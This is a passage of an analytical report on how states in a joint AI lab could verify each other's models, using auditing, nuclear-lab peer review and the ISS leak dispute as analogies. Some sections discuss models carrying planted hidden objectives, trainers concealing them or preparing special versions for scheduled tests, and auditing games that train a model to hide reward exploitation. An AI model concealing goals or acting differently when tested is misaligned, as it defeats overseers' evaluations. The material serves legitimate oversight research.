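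Early studies of US companies mostly found that auditors did better once they had experience with a client. Carcello and Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, with no rise in fraud when the firm had been there a long time. In 2002, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds had found a similar pattern in the general quality of accounts. Neither study was an experiment. Companies in trouble change auditors more often, and audit firms drop clients they distrust, so long relationships may look good partly because the bad ones ended early. Enron was an exception, as Andersen had been its auditor since the 1980s.

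During the debate on Sarbanes-Oxley, three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms periodically, not just audit partners. Congress instead asked GAO to study the idea. GAO reported in 2003 that mandatory firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, because it would raise costs and lose the previous firm's knowledge of the client. It suggested waiting to see how the other reforms worked.

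In 2011 the PCAOB reopened the question of whether companies should have to change audit firms. Its then chairman, James Doty, said inspectors kept finding auditors who showed "seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" for their clients. Hatfield thought that changing firms would be excessive. He and two colleagues had compared changing firms with changing partners and found that familiarity did grow over time, but that changing firms had no significant benefit over changing partners. Most of the companies and audit firms that commented on the proposal opposed it, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid it. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB dropped the proposal early the next year. The evidence on experience therefore had some influence on the decision, but so did a good deal of politics. The European Union, by contrast, has required large companies to change audit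 firms since 2016, generally after ten years.

Partner rotation is a compromise because the new lead partner inherits the firm's files and most of the team. This preserves much of the knowledge about the client, but also the firm's interest in keeping that client. A joint lab that rotated testing duties among its states would face the same trade-off, and each new team would have less time to learn, since a model may be obsolete before the team has spent two years on it.

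### The trial in Gujarat

The US reforms applied to every listed company at about the same time, so nobody can compare those companies with similar ones left under the old rules. The Gujarat trial allows a comparison of this kind (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. The auditor made three visits of about a day each and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

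The court had included safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, a stricter limit than any US regulators have imposed.

Even so, the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use in enforcement. Factories said they had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

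The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile plants, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, they changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random fifth of the auditors' readings and measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
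- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched those of the engineers. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
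|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings that the engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of factories as over the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59 per cent over it. The engineers also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors reported, so some factories got worse readings than they deserved. Auditors apparently found it convenient to write down a reading just under the limit without measuring anything. The reform cut false passes by about 80 per cent, but the second row of the table shows that some auditors were still inventing convenient readings.

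The most useful evidence for a joint lab comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system than under the old one. This suggests that the reform changed how the same firms reported, and did not only attract more honest firms. The evidence is weaker for the smaller set of readings that the engineers also checked, where the estimated improvement within firms was in a similar direction but not statistically significant.

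Factories also polluted less under the reformed system. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to be sure of. The reduction came largely from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings. They thought the extreme readings were real because those factories had records of violations.

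### Why the trial cannot say which change worked

Every factory in the reformed group got all four changes, so the trial measured their combined effect, not the separate effects of changes such as random assignment or repeat checks. With 473 factories, separate groups for each change would have been too small to give clear answers.

Duflo and colleagues also had reasons to think that some of the changes would not work on their own. If the factory still chose its auditor, paying auditors from a central fund would not stop it from shopping around for a lenient one. If repeat checks were the only change, auditors known for leniency would still win business. A randomly assigned auditor would have an incentive to skip measurements if the fee didn't cover their cost.

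Duflo and colleagues found some hints about the effects of the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. But they did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that January could have contributed. In the old system, auditors became more accurate after a recent surprise check, which suggests that the checks helped, though the researchers call this evidence tentative. They found no sign that higher pay worked simply by making auditors better off, since audit firms working in both groups had the extra income whichever factory they visited.

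If a joint lab copied only the easiest part of the package, for example by paying testers from a common fund but letting the training team choose them, it would have little reason to expect the same result.

Pollution auditing also has an advantage over AI evaluation, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney and get a number close to the truth. In a joint lab, a second team can rerun the first team's tests on the same checkpoint and discover invented or careless results. But if both teams use tests that miss a hidden objective, they will reach the same wrong conclusion. Repeat checks would therefore work better against false reporting by testers than against a training team that knows how to hide something from the testers.

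Advance notice also matters. Auditors in both groups booked their visits in advance, so a factory could have run its filters for the visit and switched them off afterwards. The engineers came unannounced. The training team in a joint lab could prepare a special version of the model for a scheduled test, which is a good reason to let testers pick a checkpoint themselves without warning.

### Rules for testers whom a state employs

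Most of these rules can be adapted for a tester whom state B lends to a joint lab to examine a model trained by state A's engineers.

| Rule for auditors | Counterpart for a tester from B | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| No checking one's own work | She has not worked on the model's data, training or safeguards | The few people able to test it may have helped to build it |
| No side services | Her agency does not also help the training team to fix the model | Trainers need detailed advice from whoever found the fault |
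| Lead partner leaves after five years | The head of B's test team serves a fixed term while others stay | Five years may span several generations of models |
| Cooling-off before joining the client | She cannot join the training team for a year | It does nothing about promotion at home |
| Audit committee appoints the auditor | A committee of all member states, without the training team's managers, appoints her | Every state on the committee may want the model released |
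| Random assignment and a central fund | The lab draws her from an approved list and pays a fixed rate from joint funds | B still controls her career when she returns |
| Unannounced repeat checks | A second team reruns some of her tests | Both teams may miss the same fault |

The ban on side services would be the hardest to apply strictly. An auditor can tell a company that its accounts are wrong and leave the correction to the company's accountants, but a tester who finds that the model will help with a cyberattack may understand best how to fix the problem. The lab could let her explain the fault and how to reproduce it, but have somebody else test the repair.

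Under Rule 2-01, an audit firm, the people on the audit team and their immediate families may not own any shares in the client. This restriction has no workable counterpart in a joint lab, because every member state owns part of the lab. If the lab applied the rule literally, none of its members could supply testers, and the work would have to go to private firms or to states outside the project. Those outsiders would have no stake in the model's success, but A might be even less willing to show them the weights.

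Auditors can also resign. Andersen's partners could have dropped the Enron account in February 2001, which would have warned investors because US listed companies must disclose an auditor's resignation. B's tester can resign too, but B would still part-own the lab and she would still be a citizen of B. The rules for auditors are designed for ties that end when people sell their shares, finish a contract or wait out a year. Her nationality would not end in these ways, and she may have family, a pension and a security clearance at home.

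The Gujarat trial gives some grounds for optimism, since the same audit firms reported differently once the factories no longer chose and paid them. But those auditors' conflict of interest came mostly from fees, which the researchers could reroute through a central fund. B's tester doesn't depend on A's engineers for her income, so the fund would instead have to make her less dependent on her own government. It could do that only if B had no easy way to reward or punish her afterwards.

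## Los Alamos and Livermore reviewing each other's nuclear weapon designs

Two US government laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, design the nuclear parts of the country's warheads, and each reviews the other's work, somewhat as rival AI companies have begun to test each other's models. Unlike financial and pollution auditors, who don't need to be able to run the businesses they examine, these reviewers are competing designers with comparable skills, their own computer models and access to the same secret data.

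### Why there are two laboratories

Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 1952 the government opened a second laboratory at Livermore, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Livermore was also meant to guard against groupthink and blind spots, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). It had orders to pursue designs different from those of Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 the laboratory was meeting military requirements. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War.

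In those years the laboratories reviewed each other's work only occasionally, often after a failed test. They had less need for review because they could explode a device to see whether it worked, and the US carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Still, one laboratory could sometimes stop the other's bad idea. Livermore researchers had developed a concept for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, and had begun testing it, when Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible.

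The US stopped explosive testing in 1992. Since then the laboratories have had to judge ageing warheads from old test results, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulations. Los Alamos and Livermore use different simulation software and different models of the underlying physics, so both trust their results more when they are similar. The laboratories look for the reason behind any disagreement.

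Agreement is weaker evidence than an explosion was, since both laboratories rely on the same archive of old tests and could share a mistaken assumption. Disagreement can also be hard to settle. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the National Academies committee, told a congressional hearing that the two laboratories' models give different answers, "So the question is, which one is right?" (The House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016) is the record of that hearing.)

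### How the yearly review works

In 1995 President Clinton ordered a yearly report on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable without explosive tests, and Congress later required it by law. Each laboratory's director must assess every type of weapon the laboratory is responsible for and tell the government whether any problem can be resolved only by an explosive test.

The other design laboratory makes its own assessment. The laboratories tried this on a large scale in 1996 and 1997, when two independent teams re-examined one entire warhead, its test history and its inspection records. The laboratories found this cumbersome and replaced it with smaller reviews. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore set up the present system in 2008 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that funds and oversees the laboratories, and Congress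 then authorised it.

The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* allows the head of NNSA to form teams of weapons experts from the laboratory that does not have lead responsibility for a warhead. These teams have access to all the data from inspections and past underground tests, for every weapon in the stockpile, and must pursue their own calculations and experiments. The Code's *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan* requires NNSA to plan how each laboratory will get "full and complete access to all weapons data" for these reviews. This is close to access parity, and it covers the raw data as well as the designers' conclusions.

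Each director must also appoint a red team, a group of experts who challenge the assessments. The red team includes people from both of the other laboratories and examines the rival laboratory's evaluation as well as the director's own. The law requires red teams but only permits the rival laboratory's evaluation teams, so NNSA could stop using the evaluation teams without asking Congress.

Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, described the calendar from the Los Alamos side. Four Livermore teams assess four Los Alamos weapons.

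| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | NNSA sends Los Alamos its instructions for the year |
| February | The Los Alamos director appoints the red team |
| April | The Livermore teams give preliminary reports to the Los Alamos technical staff |
| July | They report to the deputy director in charge of weapons |
| August | They brief the director, and the red team submits its written report |
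| By 30 September | The director signs a letter to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their two departments |
| December | The Livermore teams deliver their written reports |
| By 1 February | The Secretaries send the letter to the President |
| By 15 March | The President forwards it to Congress |

A disagreement goes first to the engineers concerned, who have several months to find an error on either side. If they can't agree, the director hears both accounts and decides what to write in the letter, which must summarise the findings of the rival and red teams. The Secretaries may add comments but must pass the letter on "without change". If the President doesn't forward it to Congress in time, the directors must brief the defence committees by the end of March. The commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the deployed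 weapons, writes a separate letter with advice from retired weapons experts, so senior officials don't depend on the laboratories alone.

The reviewers are less independent of management than their access might suggest. Livermore's teams report to the Los Alamos director, who also specifies the issues they assess. That director writes the summary that reaches the President, and signs it before the teams' written reports are due. The director could therefore play down a disagreement to some extent, though the red team would probably notice. The letters are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether this has happened or how often the two laboratories disagree. The reviewers are more independent in one respect than the checkers NASA once hired for the Shuttle, because they work for Livermore and the Los Alamos director can't cut their budget.

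### What the National Academies found

Congress asked for an outside assessment of these reviews, and a National Academies committee concluded in 2015 that they were generally "healthy and robust". Each of the three laboratories took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, roughly half of which involved only its own staff.

The committee's best example of what the rival laboratories achieve together is their work on the physical properties of plutonium. Los Alamos and Livermore had modelled these properties in fundamentally different ways and disagreed for years. They then closely compared how well each approach fitted the data, settled some of their disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations.

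In two other examples, people from outside the rivalry contributed more. Sandia's staff missed a mathematical error in work on a safety feature, despite several in-house reviews. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about plutonium ageing until someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not weapons, suggested a method that both adopted. These cases suggest that a reviewer doesn't always need to be a rival builder. The committee warned that reviewers who are too close to a technology can overlook its subtle weaknesses, and it thought the benefit of outsiders justified the time they need to learn.

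The British reviewer is the closest example in this case of a cross-national evaluator, and the episode is encouraging. But Britain is an unusually close nuclear weapons partner of the US, and after 1962 it carried out its own nuclear tests jointly with the US in Nevada. The reviewer also worked on one problem, with Sandia's agreement, and was not certifying a warhead on Britain's behalf.

The committee found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course, and gave two reasons. The designers are good and usually get things right. Much of the benefit also comes before the review begins, because designers who have to explain their work to expert critics redo their calculations and find their own mistakes. This preparation would also be useful in a joint lab, but only against honest error, because someone who had planted a hidden objective would use the time to conceal it better.

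The committee also looked for problems that a review had missed and found no clear cases. I would give this finding little weight for the nuclear parts, because without explosive tests a missed fault could stay hidden for decades. The laboratories also supplied most of the examples themselves.

### What weakened the reviews

Outside the major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to invite or what to do about the findings. Sandia had good guidance but used fewer outsiders than the guidance called for. Findings also did not always lead to action. In one case at Sandia, a review was not rigorous enough to persuade the production team to pay for a proper repair. In others, the Air Force or Navy decided not to act, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

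The two laboratories were also becoming more alike. Staff and managers moved between them, and NNSA encouraged them to share software and methods. Sharing saves money, but two teams that use the same software will tend to make the same mistakes. In written questions after the hearing, Representative Jim Cooper asked whether reviews would suffer if the two laboratories had identical boards. Peercy and his co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, replied that the reviews would stay independent as long as each director watched for the problem. This safeguard is weak because the directors answer to those boards.

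The committee also expected that within about a decade, no one left on staff would have designed or tested a nuclear weapon. It recommended regular design competitions, extending to building prototypes that would never enter the stockpile, so that a new generation could learn through practice. This was the most controversial part of the study. Critics feared that it would encourage an arms race, and Peercy acknowledged that some of the study's outside reviewers had not fully supported its conclusions.

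Rivalry between the laboratories caused trouble in one case, when they competed in the 2000s to design a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each criticised the other's design in a large meeting attended by NNSA and Defense Department officials. The criticism improved both designs, but the teams had to deliver it in front of the people who would choose between them, before they could answer each other privately. Congress later cancelled the programme. According to the National Academies, the episode left deep resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that remained in 2015.

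The yearly reviews are calmer because nobody wins or loses funding by them, and current and former directors thought this was an important reason for their success. So rivalry probably helps most by maintaining two skilled groups that think differently. When a contract depends on the review, reviewers may find more faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them or to hide faults in their own designs.

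### Later official assessments

The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore still submit their yearly assessment letters. In Sandia Lab News (2025), Sandia's director described three independent teams at Sandia that carry out their own assessments. When Congress moved the law to a different part of the U.S. Code in December 2025, it kept the provisions for rival teams and red teams.

*Plutonium Aging* (March 2026), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, warned that some statistical analyses of old data are "difficult, and risky", especially when the data were not designed to answer the question at hand. It called for full documentation and rigorous external peer review of such work. Apparently, review by a second laboratory with the same old data is not always enough. GAO noted that many of the scientific facilities NNSA relies on in place of explosive tests are decades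 old. Neither assessment measured how well the laboratories review each other, so the 2015 study remains the fullest evidence on that.

### If the second laboratory belonged to another country

Los Alamos and Livermore serve the same state, get their money from the same agency and hold the same clearances. If Livermore finds a flaw in a Los Alamos warhead, both laboratories want the US to fix it, and what Livermore learns already belongs to the US government. At least four things would change if engineers from state A built an AI model and AI developers from state B reviewed it.

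The review would transfer skill from A to B. To check A's model the way Livermore checks a Los Alamos warhead, B's developers would need A's training data, methods and records of failed runs. They could then apply what they learned to B's own national projects. B's share in the joint lab may entitle it to the model, but A could still argue that this doesn't cover its engineers' know-how. A US law gives the two laboratories access to each other's data, while B would have to rely on a treaty.

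B would also want a different reporting line, since it would hardly accept its reviewers reporting only to the head of A's training team and letting that person write the summary. But if every finding went straight to all the governments, the reviews might come to resemble the warhead competition, with engineers defending themselves in front of ministers. The committee recommended that in future competitions, engineers answer criticism among themselves before anyone presents results to outsiders. A joint lab could do the same within a fixed limit of, say, two weeks, then send B's original report and A's reply, both unchanged, to every member state.

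Like NASA's checkers and builders, Los Alamos and Livermore share a government that can settle any remaining disputes, and neither expects sabotage from the other. A and B could appeal only to the joint lab's council, and B's reviewers could not assume good faith. It would help B's reviewers to recalculate results from raw data, as the US laboratories do, because thousands of consistent records are harder to falsify than one report. This would work only if A's engineers couldn't edit the records first.

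The comparison is also imperfect because testers can run an AI model as often as they like, while nobody may explode a warhead. Sandia is a better guide here, since it can test most of its weapon parts directly and has relied less on a rival laboratory than Los Alamos and Livermore have. Much of what a joint lab needs to know, such as how well a model finds software flaws, can also be tested directly, and competent testers could measure it without being able to build a frontier model. A second team of builders would be most valuable for detecting hidden objectives, which are closer to the nuclear case because the behaviour that matters may never appear in a test.

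### What it costs to keep two expert teams

The committee thought that the benefits of keeping independent teams in both design laboratories would probably outweigh the extra cost. It did not say how much a whole second laboratory would cost. It proposed design competitions, perhaps every five years, involving a few dozen staff. It expected most of the money for these to come from research budgets, which in 2015 were about $412 million for science and $136 million for engineering. Those sums are for a system that already has two fully equipped laboratories.

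Maintaining a second group of experts would be more awkward in a joint lab. B's reviewers would stay expert only if they kept training advanced models, which takes expensive chips and top researchers. If B ran a full frontier programme for this purpose, it would recreate the national competitor that a joint lab is supposed to make unnecessary. Training smaller models with the lab's methods might be enough, but skill with those may not carry over to the largest ones.

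The US laboratories have also tried a cheaper way of giving a second team real knowledge of a design. In 2001 NNSA gave Livermore the job of refurbishing a warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Livermore's engineers had to study the whole design in order to change it, and Los Alamos then reviewed their work. A joint lab could let A's engineers train one version of a model and B's engineers develop the next from it. B's team would learn a great deal about A's work without a separate national programme. But B's team would then be a builder too and could plant something in the model, so state C would need someone able to check both teams.

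## Safety certification and the air-leak dispute on the International Space Station

On the International Space Station, the people who judge whether the hardware is safe answer to different governments. NASA, Russia's Roscosmos, and the space agencies of Canada, Europe and Japan run the station together. Crews have lived aboard continuously since 2000, and a serious fault in one country's module could kill another country's astronauts. Air has leaked on and off since 2019 through cracks in a tunnel at the Russian end. NASA and Roscosmos studied the same cracks for years and disagreed about what caused them and how dangerous they were.

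### Who certifies what

The partner governments signed the agreement that governs the station in January 1998. It makes NASA responsible for the overall safety requirements, and each partner responsible for detailed requirements for the parts it supplies. Under separate memoranda between NASA and the other agencies, each agency certifies its own parts and NASA leads the safety reviews of the station as a whole. NASA has delegated some reviews, so European and Japanese panels, for instance, can apply NASA's requirements to experiments and other equipment that their own agencies send up.

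*NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024), a report by NASA's Office of Inspector General, describes how certification works for the station's ageing structure. Boeing monitors and certifies the US segment under a contract with NASA. For the Russian segment, NASA relies on Roscosmos's certificate. NASA officials told the auditors they were confident that Roscosmos could certify its segment to 2030, even though the two agencies were already arguing about the tunnel.

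In a joint lab, the equivalent would be for state A to certify the model that its own engineers trained, under safety rules the members had agreed on. This arrangement is workable on the station partly because the station consists of separate modules joined at hatches, so each agency can take responsibility for its own. A model can't be divided that way because the training team's choices affect the weights as a whole, so state B could not certify its own part and leave the rest to A.

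### What the partners can see

The 1998 agreement requires each partner to transfer the technical data that both sides of the transfer consider necessary for their duties. Data needed for safety, or for fitting the parts together, should normally pass without restrictions. But a partner may restrict the use of detailed design and manufacturing data and the related software, and it need not transfer anything that its own laws forbid it to share.

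This is much weaker than access parity. Both sides must consider the data necessary, so the agency that built a module helps decide how much an outside checker needs to know. The US law on warhead reviews, by contrast, gives the rival laboratory all the weapons data.

Roscosmos shared a good deal about the tunnel with NASA. According to the Inspector General, their joint investigation included sharing metal samples, welds and Roscosmos's own investigation reports. NASA therefore did not have to rely only on Roscosmos's word, but it still depended on Roscosmos for much of the evidence. The leak itself was harder to hide, because the modules share air whenever the hatches between them are open, and everyone's instruments show a loss of pressure.

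NASA could see the evidence and object to the repairs Roscosmos planned inside a Russian module, but Roscosmos had the authority to decide on them.

### A leak that kept coming back

The station always loses a little air. In September 2019 the partners noticed that it was losing slightly more than usual, according to a NASA notice reproduced by collectSPACE. Spacewalks and visiting spacecraft also affect the pressure, so engineers took months to gather enough data. In August 2020 the three people aboard spent a weekend in Zvezda, a Russian module with living quarters, as part of the search. The source was a small tunnel, called the PrK from its Russian name, between Zvezda and a docking port for cargo ships.

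Cosmonauts sealed the cracks they could find, but air kept escaping. In 2021 the Inspector General recommended that NASA identify and reduce the risks from the cracks before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA's managers agreed only in part. In 2022 the US government extended the station's life to 2030, when the cause of the cracks was still unknown.

The leak doubled to a little over two pounds of air a day in February 2024 and peaked at 3.7 pounds (1.7 kilograms) a day in April (Rabie, 2026, *After Years of Air Leaks*). Further repairs reduced it by about a third, according to the Davidson Institute, an Israeli science education organisation. In June 2025 NASA postponed a private mission to the station, apparently to check whether the latest repairs had worked, and a month later it confirmed that the leaks had stabilised (*Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter*).

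In March 2026 Joel Montalbano, a senior NASA official, told a House committee that the leaks had stopped but that NASA was "still worried about the structure there", as reported in isstracker.pl's *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks*. Sealant can block a crack without strengthening the metal around it. The leaks resumed in May, according to Ars Technica's *Russia appears set to address long-term, serious space station cracks*.

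AI developers can make a similar mistake. If testers find that a model helps with a dangerous request, the training team can train it to refuse that request, and it will then pass the test. But the model may still be able to help, and may do so if the request is worded differently.

### Two judgements of the same cracks

The disagreement became public in November 2024, when NASA's advisory committee for the station held its first open session since March 2020. The committee's chair, former astronaut Bob Cabana, reported on a meeting with its Russian counterparts in Moscow that September. The two sides disagreed about the causes and risks of the leaks, according to *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS*.

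Roscosmos engineers mainly blamed metal fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated small vibrations can produce. NASA engineers suspected several causes acting together, including stress from air pressure, stress left over from manufacture, the metal's properties, and its surroundings. Reducing vibration should slow the cracking if vibration is the only cause, but new cracks could still appear if the metal is also corroding or was under strain from the start.

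Cabana said the Russians did not think "catastrophic disintegration" of the tunnel was realistic, while NASA was concerned that it could fail catastrophically (*The ISS has been leaking for 5 years*). Earlier that year, NASA's station managers had raised the leak to the top of their risk scale, rating both its likelihood and its impact five out of five.

But NASA's staff did not all describe the risk in the same way. According to the Inspector General's report that disclosed this score, NASA officials responsible for the station's hardware, like their Russian counterparts, saw no immediate risk to its structure and had no current long-term concerns about it. SpaceNews later described NASA as playing down the concerns because repairs had recently slowed the leak. Nationality therefore explains only part of the disagreement. A joint lab that heard from one tester per country could easily mistake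 one engineer's opinion for a national position.

Both agencies seem to have been sincere. Roscosmos gave NASA samples and reports, and its own cosmonauts worked in the tunnel. But each agency also had a practical interest in the outcome. Roscosmos used the tunnel to unload cargo ships, so it had a reason to keep the tunnel open. NASA wanted to keep the station running to 2030, which may have made some of its officials reluctant to call the structure unsafe. Nobody outside the two agencies can be sure how much these interests affected the engineers' judgement.

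Honest engineers could disagree for so long because nobody could bring the tunnel back to Earth and test it until it broke. They had to estimate the chance of a rare failure from samples, pressure readings and calculations. Astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, quoted in Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026), thought it unlikely but not impossible that a small crack would suddenly become catastrophically larger. People who accept that estimate could still disagree about whether to close the tunnel, depending on whether they want proof of danger before they stop using it or proof of safety before they continue. More data about the metal won't settle which standard of proof to apply.

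More data did help the engineers narrow down the cause. When the advisory committee met the Russians again in March 2026, the remaining possibilities were fatigue from pump vibration and cracking from environmental corrosion (*Eliminating air leaks did not remove the problem of cracks*). Los Alamos and Livermore reduced their differences over plutonium in much the same way. But the tests were still going on six and a half years after the first signs of the leak.

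Evaluators of an AI model could reach a similar impasse. Suppose testers from B find that a model writes flawed security code in 3 per cent of trials when the request mentions a government office, and in 1 per cent otherwise. They suspect a hidden objective, while A's engineers think that requests from government offices tend to involve older, more difficult software. Both groups have seen every transcript, and both explanations are plausible. Further tests might settle the question in a month or never, and meanwhile the lab would have to decide whether anyone may use the model.

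### Acting without agreement

NASA and Roscosmos both accepted that at some point the leak would be too fast to tolerate, and they planned to close the hatch to the tunnel before then. But in 2024 NASA's Inspector General found that they had not agreed on what rate was too fast. Roscosmos's confidence that it could monitor the leak and close the hatch in time therefore offered limited reassurance.

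NASA and Roscosmos did agree on some precautions. They kept the tunnel closed when it was not in use, which reduced the loss of air, and tried to limit how long it was under pressure. When cosmonauts were using it, NASA's astronauts and the other non-Russian crew stayed in the US segment behind a closed hatch. This let NASA protect its crew without first persuading Roscosmos that the tunnel was dangerous.

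The arrangement came under strain in June 2026. While unloading a cargo ship, the Russians found that the leak had returned to two pounds a day and identified new places where air might be escaping. According to Universe Monitor's *Cracks in the International Space Station are causing air leaks*, which relays Ars Technica's reporting, Roscosmos first proposed a repair with a drill but dropped the idea when NASA objected. It then planned to saw off a load-bearing bracket to get a better look at one of the suspected leaks. Roscosmos was less worried than NASA about the tunnel breaking up, but it now wanted the more drastic repair, which NASA feared might itself damage the tunnel.

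NASA could not forbid the cutting. On 5 June it ordered five astronauts into a docked SpaceX capsule, ready to leave if the structure failed. Roscosmos maintained that the crew was not in danger, but later that morning it called off the cutting and took more measurements instead. NASA said it "strongly supported" that decision. The astronauts went back to work after about an hour and a half, according to allAfrica's *Cracks in the International Space Station Are Causing Air Leaks* (2026). The timing suggests that NASA's order influenced Roscosmos, but neither agency has explained why Roscosmos stopped.

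In August the Russian technology site iXBT reported that the module was no longer losing air and that NASA had confirmed this (Dexter (2026), in *Российский модуль МКС больше не теряет воздух*). But by late October, Roscosmos was reportedly preparing to close the tunnel permanently. Rabie cites a Russian space analyst, Georgy Trishkin, whose sources claimed that NASA had pressed Roscosmos to close it. Neither agency had issued a statement when Rabie wrote. The journalist Anatoly Zak writes that the partners decided on the closure (Zak, in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*).

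The closure complicates Russian cargo flights. Cargo ships bring supplies and also fire their engines to adjust the station's orbit, which is best done from the port at the end of the tunnel. Under the new plan, each ship that does both jobs will dock at another Russian module to unload, then move to the tunnel port with the hatches shut. The first ship to follow this plan was due to launch on 24 November 2026.

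So the two agencies could take the safest course, closing the hatch permanently, without settling their argument about the cracks. They could perhaps have done so earlier. The Inspector General noted in 2024 that the station could work with the hatch permanently closed, though it would lose a cargo port and use some extra propellant. But the agencies had not agreed on a limit, so each new repair gave them a reason to wait.

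For most of the dispute, the working rule was that Roscosmos decided what to do with its module and NASA decided where its astronauts should be. This gave NASA some protection because it could close a hatch between its crew and the tunnel. B would have roughly similar protection if it could refuse to use A's model in its own ministries. That would not protect B if A used the model anyway and someone then stole it or turned it against B's networks.

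NASA and Roscosmos have no common superior to decide for them when they disagree, unlike NASA's software checkers and the projects they examine. A joint project therefore needs a rule for what happens while its evaluators disagree. The best time to write it is before training begins, when nobody knows whose model will fail which test. The members could agree, for example, that a certain rate of unexplained security flaws will delay a release even if A's engineers think they have an innocent explanation.

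### What shared danger adds

Both agencies have strong reasons to be honest about the station. If Roscosmos concealed a growing crack, it would endanger its own cosmonauts first. The agencies also depend on each other's equipment. The station needs Russian engines to hold its orbit. In November 2026, NASA confirmed that American and Russian crews would continue to fly on each other's spacecraft, according to the Russian radio station Говорит Москва (*NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*).

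The cosmonauts faced more of the danger, because they worked in the tunnel while NASA's astronauts stayed behind a hatch. Yet the Russian side was less worried than NASA. Shared danger can discourage a partner from hiding what it knows, but it doesn't prevent overconfidence.

If a jointly trained AI model gives bad advice in B's hospitals, the engineers in A who trained it may be thousands of miles away. They will not be among the patients, and they may not hear about the harm for months. The lab could recreate some of the shared risk by requiring A's hospitals and ministries to use the same version of the model as everyone else. A would then have more reason to look for ordinary faults and report them. The requirement would do little against a hidden objective that affects only requests from B, because A could use the model every day without being harmed.

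## Experiments that varied how much testers could see of an AI model

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. This tests whether outsiders would find such an objective. Researchers can also vary what the searchers may see and use, to estimate how much restricting access hinders testers.

### Four teams looking for one objective

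In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The team that failed had only black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded.

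Testers with deeper access could use different methods. Summarizing the game in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, while sparse autoencoders could. A sparse autoencoder is a program that separates a model's internal activity into patterns, many of which people can label, so it requires white-box access. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that works without access to the internals. They had the model write an imaginary user's next message, which can reveal things it has learned to hide in its own answers.

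Four teams are too few to show how much the access helped. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, it would be the black-box team a quarter of the time by chance. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky in its choice of methods. No one can repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer. The game shows that capable people with deep access can find an objective that the trainers tried to hide. It provides no evidence about false alarms, because the teams had no models without a hidden objective to examine.

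### Tests for models that underperform on purpose

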